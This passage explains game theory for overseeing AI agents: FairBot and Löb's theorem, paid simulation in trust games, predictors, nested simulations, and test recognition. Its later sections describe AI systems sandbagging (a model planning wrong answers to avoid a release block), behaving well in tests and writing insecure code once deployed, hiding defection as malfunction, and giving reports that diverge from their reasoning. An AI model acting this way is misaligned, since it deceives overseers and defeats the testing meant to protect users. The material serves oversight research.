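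Level 0 represents a case in which Peano Arithmetic contradicts itself. A contradictory system proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Higher levels rule out progressively more of these failures. For programs of this kind, Peano Arithmetic can prove a move only if the program makes it at every level. It can therefore prove that two FairBots cooperate, but not that FairBot defects against DefectBot. Proving that requires the extra assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which it cannot prove itself, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

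Without a proof of what its opponent will do, FairBot defects and RaifBot cooperates. This default decides which of the two consistent outcomes each reaches against its own copy. Two RaifBots defect, even though RaifBot cooperates by default. When FairBot plays RaifBot, the same calculation shows that FairBot defects and RaifBot cooperates, because neither can prove what the other will do. An overseer has to choose a similar default. It can approve an action only if it can prove that the agent will behave properly, or block it only if it can prove that the agent won't.

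#### Opponents that FairBot handles badly

FairBot also cooperates with a program that would cooperate whatever FairBot did. PrudentBot cooperates only when it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and copies of itself but defects against programs that always cooperate.

PrudentBot may assume that Peano Arithmetic is consistent when it looks for the proof about DefectBot. Without this assumption, it couldn't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, since FairBot cooperates at level 0. PrudentBot would then defect against FairBot from level 1 on.

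Barasz and colleagues also describe a family of programs that defect at the first few levels and then cooperate if their opponent does. FairBot fails to cooperate with them because a single defection at a low level rules out the proof it needs. Any program like FairBot that searches for proofs and defects against DefectBot will fail in the same way against a member of the family that defects for enough levels first. No version of the proof search gets the best result against every opponent.

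### Löb's theorem

The proof that FairBots cooperate with each other uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system such as Peano Arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P. The conditional expresses trust in the system's own proofs, but the system can prove it only for statements that it can prove anyway.

The levels make the theorem easier to understand. "If P is provable, then P" means that P is true at a level whenever it is true at all the levels below. Level 0 has no levels below it, so P is true there. P is therefore true at level 1, then level 2, and so on, as in an ordinary proof by induction.

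The proof itself uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability. L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too.
2. If L is provable, the system can also prove that it is, by checking the proof. Combining this with step 1, P is provable.
3. By the theorem's assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, then P is true.
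4. Step 3 is what L says, so the system has proved L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

For two FairBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does. From the programs' code, Peano Arithmetic proves that A is true if B is provable, and that B is true if A is provable. It therefore also proves that "A and B" is true if "A and B" is provable. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic then proves "A and B", so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

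#### Searches with a length limit

The FairBot in this argument can search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. In 2016 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. He showed that two FairBots that look only at proofs of at most *k* characters still cooperate if *k* is large enough.

This is surprising because a transcript of one program's search would be far longer than *k* characters, so neither program could use it as a proof that the other will cooperate. The proof they need is much shorter and is based on reasoning about the code without running it, as in the argument for two unlimited FairBots. It has to include the limit *k*, but even a large *k* can be written in few digits, so the proof fits within the limit once *k* is large enough.

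The search can still be too long to be practical. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters. A FairBot that checks every string can stop early if it finds a proof, but it has to try them all before it defects against DefectBot. An overseer that approves actions only with a proof would also take longest on the actions it rejects. It could avoid the search by asking the agent's developer to supply a proof, because checking a proof is much quicker than searching for one.

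*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* notes a faster method for programs whose decision rules are formulas of provability logic: the time needed to calculate their moves grows only polynomially. The post also describes Mayhem, a real program that finds security flaws in other programs by tracing their possible paths from input to output, without needing the source code. Mayhem won a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in 2016.

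Neither method applies directly to an agent controlled by a large neural network, because nobody knows how to write the agent's decision rule as a short formula. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is artificial, since the programs exchange their code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. They say their theorems show that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

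### The same rule in programming

Some programming languages use a rule much like Löb's theorem to check endless definitions before running them. In 2000 Hiroshi Nakano introduced the approach, which programmers now call guarded recursion. It marks a value that will become available only at the next step with an operator usually pronounced "later". nLab's *Löb's theorem* sets the two rules side by side:

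Löb's theorem: □(□P → P) → □P
Guarded recursion: (later P → P) → P

Applied to programs, the second line means that a program defines a complete run if it can produce that run from a copy delayed by one step. The strategy that copies the opponent's last move meets this condition, but the cheat does not because it needs the opponent's current move. Bird and Wadler's wrapper exposes the cheat only during a game, whereas a language with guarded recursion can reject it before the game starts.

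#### Where levels match turns

FairBot's rule about provability exactly parallels grim trigger, the strategy in repeated games that cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. On each turn, grim trigger cooperates if the opponent has cooperated on all earlier turns, and FairBot's rule is the same with "level" in place of "turn". FairBot's rows in the table therefore also correctly record grim trigger's play against a copy of itself and against an opponent that always defects. A lazy program that stores its results could compute them either way.

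In both settings, each move depends only on earlier ones, so the rules allow only one sequence of moves. Barasz and colleagues rely on a theorem of provability logic that guarantees a single sequence for any program whose decisions depend only on what it can prove about its opponent's moves. Bird and Wadler guarantee a single sequence in rock-paper-scissors by requiring an honest strategy to choose each move using only the opponent's earlier moves.

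The operators □ and "later" are only partly alike. In guarded recursion, a statement that is true now normally remains true one step later, so P implies "later P". In the usual picture of guarded recursion as a series of levels, a statement true at level 1 must therefore also be true at level 0. Provability has no such rule. For example, two ContrarianBots cooperate at level 1 but not at level 0, so they cooperate even though Peano Arithmetic can't prove it.

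Treating the levels as stages in the players' thinking is only an analogy. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* suggests this reading, with one level for you imagining your opponent, another for you imagining your opponent imagining you, and so on. The post counts four levels in the usual proof that two FairBots cooperate, but only two for a version based on a lemma by James Payor, in which FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its own provable cooperation would lead the opponent to cooperate. *Is there only one FairBot?* explains that Payor's condition is equivalent to the original one. The number of levels therefore depends on how the proof is written and doesn't measure how deeply the programs reason about each other.

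The levels are not moments in time either. An overseer that watches only the first turn of a repeated game sees one real move by each player. If it instead stopped the calculation at level 0, it would learn nothing about FairBot's opponent, because FairBot cooperates with every program at that level.

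## Does a better forecast leave the overseer better off?

Blackwell showed that better evidence never hurts an overseer who reasons perfectly, as long as the agent's behaviour is fixed. But an agent that knows about the forecast may change what it does. That change can help the overseer more than the forecast does, or leave the overseer worse off than with no forecast.

### Paying to simulate before trusting

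*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI invest it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and the company split equally. If it defects, it pretends to malfunction while the company takes all $150,000. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars.

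| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts the AI | Alice 25, company 25 | Alice −100, company 150 |
| Alice walks out | Both 0 | Both 0 |

The company gains by defecting whenever Alice trusts it, so Alice walks out and both get nothing.

Suppose the company then shares the AI's code, and Alice can pay 7 for a simulation that shows exactly what the AI will do. If she always simulated, the company would always cooperate. Alice could then save the fee by trusting blindly, which would tempt the company to defect. Neither player can settle on one action, so each chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

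- Let *d* be the chance that the company sets the AI to defect. Compared with blind trust, a simulation costs Alice 7 and saves her 100 whenever the AI would have defected. The two choices are equally good when 100*d* = 7, so *d* is 7%.
- Let *s* be the chance that Alice simulates. Cooperating earns the company 25 whether she simulates or not. Defecting earns 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. The two are equally good when 150(1 − *s*) = 25, so *s* is 5/6.

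Alice then averages 16.25 and the company 25. She loses her savings in the about 1.2% of cases where the AI is set to defect and she happens not to check.

If the fee falls to 1, Alice's condition becomes 100*d* = 1, so defection falls to 1% and her average rises to 23.75. She still simulates 5/6 of the time, because that rate depends only on the company's payoffs, which the fee doesn't affect. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that changing the fee alters only the simulated player's behaviour, except at a finite number of fees where the equilibrium jumps.

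At these rates, a simulation is worth exactly what Alice pays for it, so her gain comes from the company being more likely to cooperate when it might be checked. She would gain more if she could commit to simulating slightly more than 5/6 of the time, since the company would then always cooperate. With a fee of 7, she would average about 19.2 instead of 16.25. An overseer might get this advantage by announcing a review rate and keeping to it even when reviews never find anything.

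There is also an equilibrium without trust. If the company sets the AI to defect at least 72% of the time, a simulation costing 7 would end in a refusal so often that Alice does better to walk out without running one. The company then has no reason to make the AI defect less, because Alice wouldn't see the change. A fee of 1 doesn't remove this equilibrium, although the company would have to set the AI to defect at least 96% of the time to sustain it. The equilibrium disappears only if somebody pays Alice to simulate.

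### Games in which simulation does harm

Alice and the company both gain because only a lack of trust keeps them from cooperating. Kovařík and colleagues define a generalised trust game as one in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium if the simulated player could publicly commit to an action. They prove that, barring certain ties in the payoffs, such a game has a new equilibrium that both players prefer to all the old ones if simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

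In a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can only help the player who simulates. If Alice wins by guessing a number her opponent has chosen, she wants to simulate the opponent, and the opponent wants to prevent that.

Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it, even when it uses no resources and is optional. Each cell in the next table gives Alice's payoff first, then the AI's.

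| | AI plays left | AI plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is better for the AI whatever Alice does, so Alice plays down and gets 2. The AI can play right instead if it expects Alice to simulate it. Alice sees this and plays up, her best reply, which gives her 1 and the AI 2. She would have done better if she could have proved that she couldn't simulate the AI.

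Better prediction can leave both players worse off when cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose two partners could earn 100 each from a business, and one of them keeps the profit in an account with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess means jail, so the other partner doesn't try to steal the money. If simulation took little compute, that partner could find out the password in advance. The account's owner expects this and refuses to go into business, so each partner misses out on 100.

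No known method can efficiently determine whether simulation would make both players better off in an arbitrary game. The problem is at least as hard as many that most theorists think have no efficient solution. But when the payoffs have no special pattern and simulation takes few resources, all the equilibria are quick to find.

### Knowing the action or only the odds

Alice's simulation showed what the AI would actually do. Many AI agents act partly at random, and a simulation may then show only how likely each action is. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) compares knowing these odds with knowing the action itself. Against a program that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, a player gains nothing from knowing the odds but can win every round by knowing the next move.

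Their trust game has slightly different payoffs. Cooperation gives each side 20, defection costs Alice 100 and earns the company 100, and a simulation costs 2. If Alice can learn the action, the earlier reasoning applies. The company defects 2% of the time, Alice simulates 80% of the time, and both profit. If she can learn only the odds, cooperation collapses:

1. Suppose the company means to send an AI that always cooperates. It could send one that cooperates 99% of the time instead. An Alice who simulated it would still trust it, since she would gain 18.8 on average.
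2. The same argument lets the company lower the rate to 83.3%, where trusting the AI is worth nothing to Alice on average. The fee doesn't stop the company, because Alice has already spent it when she decides.
3. Alice expects such an AI. She can't earn back the fee, so she doesn't simulate.
4. If she doesn't simulate, the company does best with an AI that always defects, so she walks out.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the simulated player sees the other player's move before acting, learning the odds never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players.

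Knowing the odds does help if Alice has a reasonable alternative to full trust. Suppose she can also trust the AI partially, by keeping her money somewhere safer but less profitable, and the AI can't tell which option she has chosen.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | Alice 20, company 20 | Alice −100, company 100 |
| Partial trust | Alice 10, company 10 | Alice −25, company 25 |
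| Alice walks out | Both 0 | Both 0 |

The company can no longer lower the AI's cooperation rate to 83.3%, because Alice prefers full trust only if the AI cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88.2%. Just below that rate, she switches to partial trust and the company's average drops from 29.4 to about 11.8. At 88.2%, full trust is worth 5.9 to Alice, which is more than the fee.

In the resulting equilibrium, the company usually sends the 88.2% AI, but 8% of the time it sends one that always defects. Alice simulates the AI in about 31% of cases and otherwise trusts it partially without checking. Simulating is useful because it shows her which of the two AIs she is dealing with. Her average payoff is 3.4 and the company's is 17.2.

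An overseer that uses rollouts to estimate how often a refund agent misbehaves is like an Alice who learns only the odds. If the agent's developer knows what rate the overseer will tolerate, it has no reason to get the rate any lower. To learn what the agent will do in a particular run, the overseer would need the agent's random draws and an exact copy of its surroundings. Alternatively, the overseer could hold each real action until it has checked that action.

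Alice would also do better if she could commit to simulating every AI and rejecting any that cooperates less than 99% of the time. The company would then do best to send an AI that cooperates exactly 99% of the time, and Alice would keep 16.8 after the fee. The models rule out such a commitment by assuming that Alice does whatever is best for her once she has seen the result. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that this assumption limits how widely their results apply.

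Less knowledge can even be better for everyone. In the password example, an owner who picks the password at random is safe from a partner who can learn only the odds. The 2024 paper uses this to construct games in which learning the odds helps both players but learning the action does not.

### Agents that can predict the predictor

An agent may have more computing power than its overseer, and may be able to work out what the overseer will predict. Decision theorists study this using Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one holding $1,000. A predictor puts $1 million in the closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

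In a version called "Agent Simulates Predictor", credited to Gary Drescher, the agent is powerful enough to simulate the predictor, so it knows what is in the closed box. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can work out from the agent's design that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that took only the closed box, whatever its simulation showed, would have got $1 million.

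*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* describes a formal model by Vladimir Slepnev that uses two proof systems, Peano Arithmetic and ZFC. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound.

- If the predictor uses short proofs in ZFC and the agent can search all proofs in Peano Arithmetic, the agent can trace the predictor's computation step by step. It takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty.
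- If they swap systems, the agent can't trace the predictor's search. It can prove, however, that the box is full exactly when it takes only that box. It does so and gets the million.

Filling the box is much like trusting the AI in Alice's game. A weak overseer can safely trust a stronger agent only if the agent won't exploit its knowledge that the overseer has decided to trust it. An agent this powerful could also do the opposite of whatever the overseer predicts, as in the diagonal argument.

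The overseer can be worse off in the same way if it is the better predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses another of Slepnev's games, in which a human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The program can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows this and writes 9, relying on the program to predict it. The program's best reply is 1, so it gets only $1 because it adjusts to whatever it predicts. If the human had known that the program would write 5 regardless, the human's best choice would have been 5 too.

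*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes that an agent in Newcomb's problem think briefly, choose a rule for using anything it learns later, and then follow that rule. The choice takes so little computation that the weaker predictor can reproduce it. The agent doesn't yet know the prediction when it chooses, so it can see that a rule of taking only the closed box leads the predictor to fill that box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only the closed box, the agent can choose a rule of doing so slightly more than 95% of the time.

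It is hard to decide when the agent should choose. If it chooses too early, it may have foolish beliefs, and if it chooses too late, it already knows the prediction. The post calls the method "a dirty trick" because the method has no principle for choosing the moment.

Not everyone agrees that the agent should leave the $1,000 behind. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent knows the contents without a simulation. He thinks it is rational to take both, even though nearly everyone who takes one box gets a million dollars and most who take both get $1,000. An overseer doesn't have to settle which choice is rational, but it does need to know whether it is dealing with an agent that takes one box or one that takes both.

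### Simulations inside simulations

Two agents could also jointly watch a simulation of themselves before they act. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that one ordinary simulation isn't enough to make them cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. After watching their simulated copies play, the agents know that they are real and that neither can affect the other's choice, so they defect.

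The result changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on. To keep the chain from running forever, the device that runs the simulations rejects each request with a probability of, say, 1%. An agent sees some number of simulated games below it but can't tell whether an agent above is watching it. Only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs.

Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in any simulation. An agent that has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real. With the payoffs used earlier, it gains 1 by defecting if it is real. If it is simulated, every pair above it, including the real pair, will see the defection and defect, so it loses 1. On average, it loses 0.98 by defecting. The agents will keep cooperating as long as the device refuses no more than half the time.

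Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement, in which a separate device runs the simulation for both players, is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. Cooper and colleagues designed programs that reach a similar result by sharing random numbers instead. Unfair outcomes can be equilibria with the device too. For instance, one agent could demand that the other accept a defection whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

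Cooperation fails if both agents know exactly how many nested simulations the device will run. Suppose the number is ten. An agent that has watched ten simulations knows it is real and defects. An agent that has watched nine knows that the real pair will defect whatever it does, so it has no reason to cooperate either, and the same reasoning applies to agents that have watched fewer. An overseer that relies on nested simulations should therefore stop them at random, or at least keep the limit secret.

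### When the agent can tell

All these simulation models assume that a simulated agent can't tell it is in a simulation, or can't act on the knowledge. Kovarik and colleagues see no obstacle to this in principle for AI agents, because a simulator could copy the stream of bits they receive from their surroundings. In practice, the difficulty depends on how much the agent interacts with the world. For example, Alice and Bob might each give a trusted third party a program that decides how much to donate to a charity. If the programs do nothing else, simulated runs can look exactly like real ones to them. If they also have to send the money from real bank accounts, the third party needs a convincing replica of the bank.

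*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives an example of how much the assumption matters. An AI that manages a user's money gets 1 for investing it and 3 for stealing it. The user simulates it once beforehand and dismisses it if it steals. Suppose the AI can't tell the simulation from reality and steals with probability *q*. Its average payoff is

(1 − *q*)(1 + 2*q*)

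which is highest, at 9/8, when *q* = 1/4. An AI that can tell invests in the simulation, steals in reality, and gets 3. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* thus puts the value of recognising the simulation at nearly two extra units for the AI, at the user's expense.

If an AI can't tell whether it is being simulated, a second simulation would stop it from stealing at all, because the best *q* falls to zero. The second simulation would make no difference to an AI that can tell.

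The AI must also be unable to remember earlier tests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 61 test problems about forgetful agents, some based on simulated safety tests. Finding such an agent's best strategy is NP-hard in general, and a leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny cases. An overseer may therefore struggle to work out how a strategic agent would respond to a given set of tests, although Tewolde and colleagues found much faster methods for computing strategies that no small change can improve.

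In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the agent can't tell tests from real use. In their example, a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and, if it passes every test, uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned. A misaligned assistant wants to write insecure code in real use and gains nothing from writing secure code. The table compares the results of its best strategy with a naive calculation that ignores strategy.

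| The misaligned assistant | Chance of passing every test | Insecure programs if it passes | Chance that an assistant that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves at random in 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| Acts strategically but can't recognise tests | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Acts strategically and always recognises tests | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

Passing the tests is no evidence that an assistant is safe if it recognises all of them. If it recognises none, it limits itself to misbehaving in about one task in a thousand, and the tests still catch most misaligned assistants. The model implies that such an assistant would never misbehave if secure work were worth at least 1/(*N* + 1) as much to it as insecure work, where *N* is the number of tests. For 1,000 tests, that is about 0.1%.

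In practice, the assistant will probably recognize only some real tasks. Suppose 1% of real tasks contain an unmistakable sign that they are real, and no test does. The assistant's best strategy is to behave well until it sees such a sign. It passes every test and then writes about 100 insecure programs, ten times as many as if it could not tell real tasks from tests. Doubling the number of tests would not reduce the number of insecure programs it writes.

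If tests often contain signs that they are tests, and real tasks seldom contain signs that they are real, a task with no signs is probably real. The assistant then misbehaves on such tasks, and a realistic test can catch it. A few tests without signs can therefore be more useful to an overseer than many tests with them, but only if real tasks also lack signs that they are real. Kovařík and colleagues also point out that no number of tests will reveal harm that the overseer can't detect or mistakes for an honest error.

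Current models sometimes notice that they are in a test or simulation. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7 in a test whose instructions implied that a high score in biology would prevent its release. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then decided this looked like a test of its ethics and answered correctly. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents doing simulated office work wrote thoughts such as "This is a constructed simulation", and some remarked on how slowly time passed between their actions. One agent wondered whether an odd detail was a clue or just a quirk of whoever wrote the scenario.

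Better simulations can remove some of the clues that a situation isn't real. GPT-5.2 took OpenAI's simulated conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real ones. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), early versions of the agents worked out that their surroundings were simulated, because the equipment readings all started at zero, the clocks counted from zero, and the crew had placeholder names. The researchers then ran the simulated plant for 24 hours before each agent's first watch and made time advance a little with every tool call.

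After these corrections, only three of the agents' reports in 672 episodes contained the word "simulation" or a closely related word, and in those three the agent did not claim to be in one. The written reasoning that several models produced alongside their reports differed from the reports on this point, so an overseer can't tell from the reports alone whether an agent believed its situation was real.
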